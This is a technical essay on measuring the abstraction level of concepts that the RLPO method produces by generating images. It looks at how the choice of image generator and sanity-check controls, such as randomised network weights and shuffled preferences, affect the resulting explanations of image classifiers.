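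Going by GoogleNet's labels alone, the level doesn't change in the main example of RLPO changing levels. GoogleNet labels the start of the "zoo" run "oxcart" and the end "tiger", which are both single classes with 10.0 bits. The "oxcart" label is probably a mistake, because a classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 classes even for a scene that fits none of them. Finding the real level at the start would take a set of pictures from that step, and the paper shows only single pictures.

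### Spread of predictions

One can tell how varied a set of pictures is without a taxonomy, by counting the different labels an independent classifier gives them. If each of ten pictures gets a different label, they cover more kinds of thing than ten pictures that all get the same one.

Baryshnikov and Ryabinin (2023), in *Hypernymy Understanding Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models via WordNet Hierarchy*, turned this into a test of image generators. A generator that understands "dog" should draw many breeds, and each picture should clearly show one of them. For picture *x*, let *p*ₓ be the classifier's probabilities, and let *p̄* be their average over all *N* pictures. The spread is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of *p*ₓ from *p̄*, which is equal to

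$$\text{spread} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_x H(p_x)$$

*H* is the entropy, with logarithms to base 2. Suppose the classifier gives one picture a probability of 1 for tiger and another a probability of 1 for zebra. The average is half tiger and half zebra, with an entropy of 1 bit, while each picture has an entropy of 0, so the spread is 1 bit. If both pictures are blends that the classifier scores as half tiger and half zebra, the average and each picture all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the spread is 0. Subtracting the second term keeps such blends from being counted as variety.

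Baryshnikov and Ryabinin count only the classes that belong under the prompt word. If a concept's pictures have drifted away from that word, as the pictures for "zoo" drift to tigers, one would have to count all classes.

The spread can't exceed log₂ *N*, because *N* pictures can show at most *N* kinds of thing. RLPO's groups of five could reach only 2.3 bits, so "animal" and "object" might both get that maximum score. Generating more pictures at the end of a run would help; Baryshnikov and Ryabinin used 32 per prompt, which allows 5 bits.

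Poor image quality can raise the spread. When Baryshnikov and Ryabinin cut the number of denoising steps below about 25, image quality fell but the spread rose. They suggest that the classifier's predictions vary more when its input is noisy or unfamiliar. This is a problem for RLPO because its updates may degrade the generator's images while steering it, which could raise the spread without making the concept more abstract.

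The spread of the generated pictures also depends on the generator's guidance setting, which controls how closely a picture must follow its prompt. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin lowered it from 7.5 to 2.5 in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a close relative of the version in RLPO, while keeping the prompts and model weights the same. Their normalised spread score rose from 0.256 to 0.289, and people chose the low-guidance pictures as the more varied set 57.5% of the time. A user who compares the spread of two concepts therefore has to keep the guidance fixed.

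Their companion measure, in-subtree probability, is the share of the classifier's probability that falls within the category named in the prompt. It didn't rise with the spread when the pictures became noisy, so it can help detect false variety. But it is usually low. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, it averaged 0.33, even though the prompts named the categories. Sometimes the generator hadn't learned the word ("phalanger") or had learned a different meaning ("convertible"). A wide spread may therefore come from pictures that don't show the category at all.

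*Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) combines spread with a taxonomy. It adds up a network's class probabilities within each broader category and measures how much the uncertainty, or entropy, falls at each step up. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 0.4 for tiger, 0.3 for lion and 0.3 for leopard. The entropy across these classes is 1.6 bits. At the level of "big cat", the probabilities add up to 1 and the entropy is 0, so all the uncertainty is about which big cat the picture shows.

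Boggust and colleagues use this to compare a network's confusions with human categories. Applied to the average prediction for a set of concept pictures, the same calculation would give the level at which the pictures no longer differ in category. However, it doesn't distinguish between sources of uncertainty. Five clear pictures of different big cats and five blurred pictures of one tiger could produce the same average prediction, though only the first set shows a general concept. The spread formula distinguishes these cases, so it makes sense to compute both measures.

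### What people recognise

Taparia and colleagues surveyed 50 participants. Each saw ten class photographs, each shown beside one concept from RLPO and one from an extraction method. Participants were asked which concept could be the reason a neural network recognises the class, and they could choose one, both or neither. The "exploration gap" is 1 minus accuracy, which in this survey is the share of answers that did not select the concept.

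| | Laymen | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration gap, extracted concepts | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| Exploration gap, RLPO concepts | 91.5% | 65.5% |

The experts were computer science graduates who knew about explainability. The paper reports 240 expert answers, but the unrounded percentages fit 220. Taparia and colleagues conclude that RLPO finds concepts that people wouldn't think of. People in the survey rarely expected these concepts to matter, but this is no evidence that the concepts are abstract. Someone may pass over a picture because it is too general, seems irrelevant or is hard to make out. The format also favoured the extracted concepts, since it is easy to choose a patch of zebra shown next to a zebra photograph.

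A smaller study by the same group suggests that recognition doesn't follow generality. They showed 19 machine-learning engineers RLPO's three concepts for zebra and asked which ones mattered to GoogleNet. All 19 chose "stripes", and most missed "running", whose pictures show trees. There are far more kinds of striped things than kinds of trees, so the engineers found the more general concept easier to recognize.

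The difference between laymen and computer scientists also suggests that the exploration gap doesn't measure abstraction. If it did, the same concepts would be much more abstract for laymen than for computer scientists. A more likely explanation is that the computer scientists knew that networks often rely on backgrounds and textures.

Asking people directly about a concept's level of abstraction is difficult. La Rosa and Gilpin had people rate whether a concept's level of detail matched that of the things highlighted in the pictures. Such a rating can show that a label fits, but it doesn't measure how general the concept is. People asked to name a concept tend to use the basic level, so they may call a set of border collies "dogs".

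Comparisons seem to work better. Pach and colleagues showed people two sets of 16 pictures and asked which set looked more similar and more focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 such questions, the majority of three answers agreed with their similarity score 79% of the time. Agreement was only 56% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, so small differences in the score mean little to people. But the question is about visual similarity, so people would choose three tigers over a striped shirt, a wasp and a road barrier, even though the latter share a clear concept, stripes.

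Asking which other things the concept fits would be closer to the definition. One could show people the generated pictures, then photographs from 40 randomly chosen classes, and ask which photographs belong with the generated ones. If they accept 12 of the 40, the concept fits about 30% of classes, or 1.7 bits. With so few classes, one standard error either way gives a range of 1.4 to 2.1 bits, which is precise enough to tell "animal" from "big cat". The method fails for very specific concepts, because a random sample of 40 classes will usually contain none that fit.

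### Bias in the measuring model

Every automatic measure uses a third model besides the network under test and the generator. Measures of resemblance use an encoder, while measures based on taxonomy or spread use a classifier. A change in the measured abstraction level can therefore come from this third model.

CLIP is a poor choice for measuring how abstract RLPO's concepts are because it isn't independent of RLPO. It filters RLPO's seed words, and its text encoder guides Stable Diffusion. If two ideas have nearly the same CLIP embedding, Stable Diffusion may generate similar images for them, and a CLIP-based measure may then also rate them as similar.

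A classifier trained on ImageNet can instead make a concept appear more specific than it is, because it learned from the same photographs as GoogleNet and is likely to share some of its mistakes. If both associate orange fur with tigers, the classifier will label a vague orange animal a tiger.

Comparisons between concepts depend less on the choice of model than single values do. Baryshnikov and Ryabinin repeated their measurements with three classifiers. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the average in-subtree probability ranged from 0.28 to 0.35 depending on the classifier, but the classifiers ranked the prompts in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 across the generators tested. For spread, the correlations were 0.88 to 0.91. Similarly, Pach and colleagues found that the encoders CLIP and DINOv2 matched human judgments about equally often, despite having very different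 baselines. These results don't rule out a bias that all the models share, and the three classifiers all learned ImageNet's classes.

The taxonomy can also be biased, since it may group things in ways that have little to do with how they look. Boggust and colleagues found that most of an image classifier's mistakes didn't follow the human categories. The classifier separated pictures by visual qualities such as colour, whereas the categories reflected biology and use. For such a network, "orange things" could be a natural general concept, but a measure based on a biological taxonomy would score it as a random mixture.

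### Which measures to combine

An example shows what the measures can and can't separate. Suppose the class is tiger, each concept has ten pictures, and the classifier makes no mistakes.

| Ten pictures of | Resemblance to tigers | Shared category, average over pairs | Spread | What people say they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tigers | high | 10.0 bits | 0 bits | tiger |
| five kinds of big cat, two of each | fairly high | 7.7 bits | 2.3 bits | big cat |
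| ten kinds of striped object | low | about 1 bit | 3.3 bits | stripes |
| ten kinds of unrelated object | low | about 1 bit | 3.3 bits | nothing |

The automatic measures put the first three sets in the right order, but only the human judgements in the last column distinguish stripes from a meaningless mixture. Human judgement is therefore necessary for concepts like stripes, which are the kind that made generation attractive.

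Information content averaged over pairs is the most defensible main measure because it follows the definition of generality most closely. It is best computed with at least two classifiers trained on different data, using the same number of pictures, denoising steps and guidance setting for every concept. If the classifiers rank two concepts differently, the difference in abstraction level is too uncertain to report. Spread is a useful check on the pictures, since a drop in shared bits without a rise in spread suggests that they are blurred or blended.

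People then need to look at the sets that score as general. If they agree on what the pictures share, the photograph test can estimate how many kinds of thing the concept fits. If they find nothing in common, there is no abstraction level to report, however low the set's information content.

Resemblance to the class belongs in a separate column, computed after subtracting the mean embedding. It is still useful for checking whether an explanation merely shows the class again. For the class "tiger", a user may want a specific concept that isn't a picture of a tiger.

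## Changing the generator while the network stays the same

If an analyst swaps the generator but keeps the network, class images and procedure the same, any change in the explanation beyond run-to-run variation comes from the generator. The swap can still miss part of the generator's influence, because two generators trained on similar images may share a bias and lead to the same wrong explanation.

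Taparia and colleagues never swapped the image generator in RLPO, so evidence about the effect of swapping it has to come from other methods. The oldest evidence is from 2016, several years before Stable Diffusion.

### Learned priors in feature visualization

Feature visualization creates a picture to activate a chosen neuron. In the simplest version, software starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the activation. The result usually still looks like noise, because a neuron responds to a huge number of meaningless pictures. Researchers therefore add a prior, a constraint that favours natural-looking pictures.

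Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator as the prior. Their generator turns a list of numbers, the code *y*, into a picture *G(y)*, and the software searches for the best code:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_y \big(\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\|\big)$$

Here Φ*ₕ* is the activation of neuron *h*, and the second term keeps the numbers in the code small. The weights of the generator and the network stay fixed, so the search can only return pictures that the generator can produce.

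Nguyen and colleagues tried four generators on the same network, CaffeNet. Each had learned to rebuild photographs from CaffeNet's activations at a different layer. The two for earlier layers mostly produced repeated fragments, while the two for later layers produced much more coherent objects. The researchers suggest that this is because each number in an early-layer code affects only a small region, so the search has to adjust every region separately, without determining whether the whole picture shows one robin or four.

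That is a large shift on the scale from texture to object, and it came from the generator, since CaffeNet stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues used one of the later-layer generators and concluded that CaffeNet's output neurons capture a lot of an object's overall structure. Someone who had only the first two generators might have concluded instead that CaffeNet recognises birds by small patches of feather.

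One study tested whether the structure in the generated images came from the generator's prior. It trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and shuffled for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The same generator produced whole, sharp, naturally coloured objects for neurons representing ordinary classes, and cut-up, oddly coloured or blurred objects for neurons representing altered classes.

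So the generator doesn't impose whole objects on every neuron. But this test varies the network, and the earlier result still holds that the choice of generator decided whether whole objects could appear at all, so the pictures depend on both the network and the generator. The generator also draws some things badly, such as the faces of people and animals for CaffeNet's hidden neurons.

Olah and colleagues (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, place such methods on a scale from using no prior, which produces noise, to picking real photographs from a dataset. Learned priors are close to the photograph end and give the most realistic pictures, but Olah and colleagues warn that it "may be unclear" which parts came from the network and which from the prior. The problem is more serious than this wording suggests, and it applies at least as much to Stable Diffusion, which can draw far more than the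 generators of 2016.

### Three generators and 41 concepts

Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough comparison of modern generators in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*. They tested whether generated pictures can replace collected photographs in methods like TCAV. They used 41 concepts, of which 25 are textures and materials, such as "striped" and "leather", and 16 are objects, such as "steeple" and "pen". For each concept, they collected 50 to 120 real photographs and generated 200 pictures with each of three generators: Flux 1.1 Schnell, GPT-Image-1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

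The experiments used two late layers from each of four image classifiers (VGG-16, ResNet-50-V2, Inception-V3 and ConvNeXt). Most results come from Visual-TCAV, a variant of TCAV that computes the concept vector by subtracting the average activation for unrelated pictures from the average for concept pictures. Its importance score measures how much a concept contributes to the class output, whereas a TCAV score only measures how often the effect is positive.

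| | Real photographs | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the real concept vector | – | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Similarity among a concept's pictures, CLIP | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Average importance score | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| Drop in importance after removing the concept | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.013 | 0.016 |

Generated and real pictures of the same concept give related but clearly different vectors (first row). The average importance scores in the third row come from the per-concept figures in Astolfi and colleagues' supplementary tables.

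For a single concept, the real and generated importance scores differed by 0.039 to 0.043 on average. That is more than half the average real score of 0.071, although Astolfi and colleagues describe the difference as low.

They also compared the full distributions of scores with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves. The gap was 0.196 for Flux, 0.245 for Stable Diffusion and 0.316 for GPT-Image-1, all with *p* below 10⁻⁶. A gap of 0.316 means that the share of scores below some cut-off differs by about 32 percentage points between real and generated images. The gaps are more informative than the *p*-values, because the test assumes that scores are independent even when they come from the same photographs and classifiers.

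For the last row, GPT-Image-1 edited the class photographs to remove the concept, for example by erasing the grass under a golf ball. The importance score then fell by 0.031 with real concept pictures and by 0.013 to 0.016 with generated ones. Astolfi and colleagues take this as another sign that generated pictures don't capture the same concept as real ones.

Most of that difference disappears when the drops are measured relative to the starting scores. The real score fell by about 44% of its average, and the generated scores by 37% to 41%. Generated concepts start out with less influence on the class output, so their scores have less room to fall. The removal seems to have worked reasonably well, since larger drops in importance went with larger drops in the class probability (a rank correlation of 0.66). Some edits are odd, though, such as a golf ball that is no longer a sphere and so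 has lost more than one concept.

The study measures how closely generated pictures match real ones, not abstraction level. A generator could draw stripes in an unrealistic style without making the concept any broader or narrower. But the study does show that the choice of generator affects how the networks respond, which would have to be true for that choice to change the level.

### Textures compared with objects

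The per-concept figures don't show that textures are easier for a generator than objects, even though textures have no complicated shape. The average cosine with the real vector was 0.53 for textures and 0.56 for objects with Flux, 0.56 and 0.50 with GPT-Image-1, and 0.56 and 0.63 with Stable Diffusion.

The source of the real photographs seems to matter more. The averages were 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the generator, for the ten objects whose photographs came from ImageNet, and 0.40 to 0.47 for the six whose photographs came from search engines. Those six include "fin", "cast iron" and "grass", which rarely appear in a picture by themselves, so the difference could also come from the concepts.

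The generators also disagree about individual concepts. For "cloister", the cosine was 0.89 with Stable Diffusion and 0.39 with GPT-Image-1. The TCAV scores, which Astolfi and colleagues also report, show similar disagreements:

| Concept and class | Real photographs | Flux | GPT-Image-1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped, for zebra | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| spotted, for dalmatian | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
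| leopard print, for leopard | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| grass, for golf ball | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.43 |

The generator could affect the abstraction level in RLPO. With the stopping threshold at 0.7, RLPO would accept the stripes from Flux as they are but keep adjusting those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, probably towards zebras. The final concept would then be more specific with Stable Diffusion 3.5, even though the network, seed word and threshold were the same. For 18 of the 41 concepts, at least one generator averaged above 0.7 and at least one didn't.

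That count is only a rough guide. The scores are averages over four classifiers and two layers, many have standard deviations of around 0.4, and a few of the 18 are very close to 0.7. RLPO also computes its scores from five pictures, not 200, and uses an older version of Stable Diffusion.

### Less variety, narrower concepts

The generated pictures of a concept resembled each other more than the real ones did, with every generator. Astolfi and colleagues found the same pattern in the classifiers. They split a concept's pictures into random halves or smaller groups and computed a vector for each group. The vectors from generated pictures were more similar to each other than those from real pictures at every group size.

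The CLIP similarity between generated and real pictures was 0.67 to 0.71, compared with 0.74 between real pictures. If both figures are averages over pairs, a generated picture is nearly as similar to a real one as two real pictures are to each other. The bigger difference is that the generated pictures are less varied.

Low variety can make a concept more specific even if every picture is correct. Stripes always appear on something, such as cloth, fur or a wall. Call this the carrier. Suppose stripes shift a layer's activations by the vector *s*, carrier *j* shifts them by *cⱼ*, and unrelated pictures average out to zero. If a share *pⱼ* of the pictures has carrier *j*, the concept vector is

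$$v = s + \sum_j p_j c_j$$

This example assumes that all these shifts have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. If ten carriers appear equally often, their shifts mostly average out, and the cosine between *v* and the pure stripes direction *s* is 1/√1.1, or 0.95. If every picture shows cloth, the cosine is 1/√2, or 0.71, and the vector represents "striped cloth" as much as "stripes". The cosine between the two concept vectors is 0.74, although both sets consist of good pictures of stripes.

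A recurring style has the same effect as a recurring carrier. If the unrelated pictures are photographs, the vector will also encode whatever distinguishes generated pictures from photographs. Astolfi and colleagues note that GPT-Image-1 often repeats a style, and of the three generators, it produced the pictures most like one another.

Some of the sameness may come from the prompts, which used one template for all textures and another for all objects. But every generator received the same templates, so they can't explain the differences between generators.

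### Retraining the generator

Fine-tuning a generator gives a cleaner comparison than replacing it with another company's, because most of the generator stays the same. *Towards Synthetic Concept Activation Vectors via Generative Models* (Campi, Borrego et al., 2025) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator in RLPO, with a version fine-tuned on a few real images. It also tested two larger models, SD XL 1.0 and SD XL Turbo.

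Fine-tuning raised the cosine between the generated and real concept vectors for "striped" from 0.48 to 0.92, while the two larger models reached only 0.62 and 0.60. The cosine also rose from 0.32 to 0.93 for "pen" and from 0.43 to 0.75 for "spotted". The average over all 34 concepts rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The cosine increased for 27 concepts and decreased for five, including "steeple", which fell from 0.85 to 0.75.

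A few extra training pictures can therefore change how a network represents a generated concept, even though the network's weights stay the same. The gain may partly reflect style, if the fine-tuning pictures came from the same collection as the photographs used for comparison. An analyst who supplies the pictures is also choosing the level of abstraction again. For example, fine-tuning on ten pictures of striped shirts would probably produce a generator that draws striped shirts.

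Campi and colleagues say in their abstract that generated concepts work particularly well for simpler concepts such as textures. Whether textures do better depends on which objects they are compared with. For the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 14 surface patterns averaged 0.74, but the ten object concepts that Astolfi and colleagues later took from ImageNet averaged 0.78. The remaining ten, such as "fin", "pen" and "taxi sign", averaged 0.54, which lowered the overall average for objects.

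Real photographs aren't a neutral standard either. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2023) examines methods that take their concepts from a labelled collection of pictures, called the probe dataset, and finds that different probe datasets lead to very different explanations of the same model. A cosine similarity of 0.92 with the vector from one collection of striped photographs therefore doesn't make a concept vector correct, since another collection might have given a different target. Generators make this problem harder to see, because an analyst can look through a folder of photographs but not through everything Stable Diffusion was trained on.

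### What RLPO's own tests show

In one experiment relevant to the generator's role, Taparia and colleagues replaced the seed words with random strings of letters and digits and ran RLPO on GoogleNet as usual. RLPO took a very long time to reach anything meaningful, and most prompts led to random pictures. They conclude that RLPO needs good starting points, but they give no numbers.

The nonsense prompts suggest that most of the content comes from the starting word and from what Stable Diffusion associates with it. This is to be expected if each update carries only one bit of information from the network. If GoogleNet's scores could guide the generator to the concepts that matter from any starting word, the choice of word would affect only how long this takes.

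But the result doesn't rule out that the search would have succeeded eventually. A more informative experiment would run the nonsense prompts for much longer and check whether the successful ones reach the same concepts, at the same level of abstraction, as runs that start from "stripes" or "zoo". Even then, every run would use Stable Diffusion, so any agreement between them could still come from the generator.

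The same objection applies to RLPO's consistency. Over three runs for zebras, pictures from the same seed had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, which Taparia and colleagues present as evidence that the concepts are reliable. This is good evidence that chance plays a small part, but it doesn't help to separate GoogleNet's contribution from Stable Diffusion's, because neither model changed between runs.

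They call reducing the biases from the generator's training data an important research direction, and add that extraction methods also depend on the available data, which is fair. They also say that anyone can "seamlessly" replace Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a better generator. The software may allow this, but they don't show that the concepts would stay the same.

They also warn that RLPO might produce non-medical pictures for a medical classifier if such pictures happen to activate it. They attribute this to the classifier, but the generator is just as necessary for it to happen. A generator trained only on X-rays would be very unlikely to draw a beach, however strongly the classifier responded to beaches.

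### How training data favours certain levels

A text-to-image generator learns which pictures go with a word from the captions in its training data. Since people usually name things at the basic level, "dog" goes with a wide range of dogs, while "animal" goes with whatever pictures happened to prompt the broader word. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{picture} \mid \text{word}) \propto P(\text{word} \mid \text{picture}) \cdot P(\text{picture})$$

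Suppose the training data contain 900 photographs of dogs and 100 of tigers, and the word "animal" appears in the captions of 1% of the dogs and 9% of the tigers (as in "wild animal"), which is nine photographs of each. A generator that has learned the captions perfectly will produce tigers half the time when the prompt is "animal", although only a tenth of the animals in its training data are tigers. If this generator is used as the source of concepts for the class "tiger", the concept "animal" will appear more relevant and more specific than it should.

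The strength of this effect in Stable Diffusion is unclear. Web captions include product names and file names as well as ordinary descriptions, and many are more specific than the basic level. The last stage of training for Stable Diffusion 1.5 used LAION-Aesthetics, a set of web pictures selected by a program that predicted people would find them attractive. Such pictures are likely to have one clear subject, which would favour recognisable objects over plain surfaces and cluttered scenes.

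This might also affect where an RLPO run ends up. An update makes one group of pictures more likely than another, but the generator's pictures could change in several ways to achieve this. Its training data contains a great many tigers but very few striped orange animals that aren't any particular species. So a small push towards orange and stripes could easily produce a tiger, even if something vaguer would have been enough for GoogleNet. With a generator trained mostly on textiles, the same push might produce orange striped cloth, which is a far more general concept.

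Some concepts are also hard to draw alone. A generator can fill a picture with stripes, but a fin usually comes with a fish, and cast iron with a pan or a stove. If every picture of a fin includes a whole fish, the fish is a carrier that the prompt can't easily remove. "Fin" and "cast iron" had some of the lowest cosines with real pictures for all three generators that Astolfi and colleagues tested, between 0.15 and 0.32. Ambiguity may also have lowered the result for "fin", since divers wear fins too.

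Taparia and colleagues applied RLPO to a classifier that separates blonde from non-blonde people. Starting from the seed "male face", RLPO began to generate men with long blonde hair, and they conclude that the classifier looks for hair that is both long and blonde. But any picture of hair shows it at some length. If Stable Diffusion tends to give blonde men long hair, the length would appear even if the classifier responded only to colour. Repeating the run with a generator that usually draws blonde men with short hair would help show whether the classifier also responds to length.

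## Changing the network while the generator stays the same

Another way to find out where the long blonde hair came from is to keep Stable Diffusion and change the classifier. If the images generated for a network that has learned nothing about hair also show men with long blonde hair, such images can't be evidence about the original classifier.

An RLPO explanation consists of concept pictures and their TCAV score. Changing the network will almost certainly change the score, but it might not change the pictures. Even if the pictures change, their abstraction level might stay the same. For example, a run could end with tigers for one network and oxen for another, showing a single kind of animal each time. An analyst therefore has to compare both what the pictures show and how general they are, and check that any differences are larger than those between repeated runs on one network.

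Four controls are especially useful: randomising the network's weights, shuffling the preferences, training the network on other labels, and planting a known shortcut. Taparia and colleagues ran none of the first three, and their hair-colour experiment only resembles the fourth.

### Saliency maps from randomised networks

Such controls first became popular for saliency maps, which are heat maps over pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers and compared the maps before and after. For the classifier Inception v3, they randomized 17 blocks of layers one after another, starting at the output, and drew new maps after each block. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change a lot.

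Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave the same maps even when every layer was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a trained network.

With integrated gradients, another popular method, the map of a bird still showed the bird after several blocks had random weights, but the positive and negative values were scrambled, so the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. The bird stayed visible because the method roughly multiplies the gradient by the picture, and the picture's structure dominates the product even when the gradient is random.

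In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95%. These networks did no better than guessing on new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still plausibly highlighted most of a handwritten digit.

Later work broadly supports these findings. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same quick drop in rank correlation for integrated gradients, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both tests to networks that locate objects. Some failures can be fixed. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified a method that multiplies gradient by input, which removed the leftover shape of the digit for a network trained on random labels. But passing the tests doesn't show that a map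 is meaningful, because a meaningless map that changed with every weight would also pass.

In RLPO, Stable Diffusion could have the same role as the bird photograph. It can draw a convincing tiger regardless of what GoogleNet has learned, so the quality of the pictures is not evidence that they describe the network.

### Randomising the weights

For RLPO, the analyst would keep the tiger photographs, the 20 seeds, the original generator and its starting noise, and give GoogleNet random weights. It makes sense to do this in two stages, because the layers up to inception4e produce the activations that determine the CAV, while the later layers determine how the tiger output responds to it. Randomising only the later layers keeps each CAV for a given set of pictures but destroys its connection to the class. If "zoo" still turns into tigers, that connection didn't cause the change. Randomising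 every layer then removes GoogleNet's learned features as well.

A single random network isn't enough, because its scores need not be close to 0.5. Suppose the analyst draws the final weights for the tiger output from a distribution that is symmetric around zero. Reversing all their signs gives an equally likely network in which every directional derivative *S(x)* also changes sign. Unless some derivatives are exactly zero, a TCAV score of *s* becomes 1 − *s*. For any fixed set of concept pictures, the average over many random networks is therefore

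$$\mathbb{E}[\text{TCAV score}] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

But one random network might give 0.9 and another 0.1. RLPO would accept the pictures at once for the first and keep updating the generator for the second. The analyst therefore needs to use several random networks and compare the pictures after the same number of updates.

If the pictures describe the trained GoogleNet, pictures from two trained runs should resemble each other more than they resemble pictures from a random run. The "stripes" pictures from repeated trained runs have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If those from random and trained runs are just as similar, GoogleNet's training contributed almost nothing to them. The TCAV score for stripes could still be informative, as it is when a person collects the pictures.

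To measure abstraction level, the analyst would compute the average shared information content at each step. If it also rises from near 0 to 10 bits with random networks, the move from general to specific doesn't come from GoogleNet's training.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Weight randomisation has produced its most surprising results with sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary size also affects the abstraction level. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a text activated the feature.

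With the largest Pythia model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. They performed at about chance only in a control where each word got a new random vector every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest model, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier also found a clear gap for a single-layer network.

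Heap and colleagues then measured how many different words activated each feature, using the entropy of its activation over words and word pieces. A feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, but it was generally lower in the random ones and didn't rise in the same way.

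This is the best evidence so far that a network's training can affect the level of an extracted concept, because the text and the procedure stayed the same. Entropy is only a rough measure of generality, since it was consistently high in the control with random word vectors, where the features had no clear meaning. The descriptions are more convincing evidence. Some features of the trained network had both high entropy and accurate descriptions, while in the random networks descriptions tended to get worse as entropy rose.

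The descriptions can be misleading about a feature's level of abstraction. The strongest examples for one feature of a random network came from "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the active word piece was "Stark" each time. Llama described this extremely specific feature as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, so the general idea came from Llama.

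One reply to these results is that random networks preserve structure in their input. Suppose an input *x* is a mixture of a few active ingredients *z*, so that *x = Dz + ε*, where the columns of *D* are the ingredients' directions and *ε* is noise. A layer with random weights *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The same ingredients are still there, in new directions, and an autoencoder may be able to find them. Real layers aren't purely linear, but Heap and colleagues ran small experiments in which random networks with a non-linear step seemed to preserve the structure or even strengthen it. They leave open whether preserving or strengthening the structure explains the transformer results.

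On this view, the autoencoder may describe the random network correctly, because the network does pass on information about single words, but a high score isn't evidence that the network learned something. Heap and colleagues make the same distinction and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks. They point to chess, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

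In the same way, stripes could still be detectable after a few random layers. An analyst might find a direction that separates striped pictures from others even in an untrained GoogleNet, so a successful CAV classifier doesn't show that GoogleNet learned about stripes.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The partly randomised autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. On artificial data with a realistic mix of common and rare features, three of four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, mostly the common ones.

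The equivalent for RLPO is to switch off the updates and score pictures from the original Stable Diffusion. This takes very little compute and would show how much of each final score was present before the updates.

### Shuffling the preferences

Random weights can change how many updates a run needs, but shuffling the preferences avoids this. The analyst first runs RLPO normally on GoogleNet and records which seed it picked at each step and whether it updated the generator. She then repeats the run with the same seeds and updates, but picks the preferred group of pictures in each pair by coin flip. The generator gets the same amount of training, but the preference labels carry no information from GoogleNet.

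If GoogleNet's feedback caused the shift from "zoo" to tigers, the shuffled runs should drift in no consistent direction and rarely or never produce tigers. If tigers appear just as often in those runs, Stable Diffusion tends to produce them under this kind of training regardless of GoogleNet's feedback.

The analyst needs several shuffled runs here too. Over 30 updates, coin flips match any fixed list of preferences 15 times on average, but in roughly one run out of 20 they match at least 20 times, and such a run could drift towards tigers by chance.

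This control is particularly useful for studying abstraction level because every update makes some of the generator's own pictures more likely, and repeated updates might reduce variety whichever pictures they favor. If a shuffled run ended with only oxcarts, it would be as specific as a normal run that ended with only tigers. GoogleNet's preferences would then explain why the normal run ended with tigers, but not why it became specific.

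### Training the network on other labels

A randomised network is an extreme comparison, since it can't do anything useful. The analyst can instead train a network of the same design on the same photographs but with different labels, such as the animals' habitat rather than their species. She then explains its "forest" output using the same tiger photographs and seeds. Concepts such as trees and undergrowth should become more important, and stripes less so.

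To test whether the network sets the abstraction level, a researcher could train one network to distinguish species and another to distinguish only animals, plants and vehicles. Many kinds of animal should raise the second network's "animal" output, so the pictures generated from "zoo" should stay more varied than those for the species network. If both runs end with tigers after the same number of updates, the level more likely comes from the generator or the class photographs than from the network.

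Zaigrajew and colleagues came close to this control when they applied LINE, their method for describing neurons, to networks trained on either ImageNet, which contains mostly objects, or Places365, which contains scenes. With ImageNet, the average AUC was 0.97 for both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. With Places365, it was 0.93 for ResNet-18 and 0.94 for ResNet-50.

These figures show that the descriptions predict activity in both kinds of network, but not how much the descriptions changed. Individual neurons in separately trained networks have no natural one-to-one match, so the comparison would have to cover whole sets of neurons. For instance, it could examine whether the Places365 networks yield more names of places, and whether those names are more general than those from the ImageNet networks.

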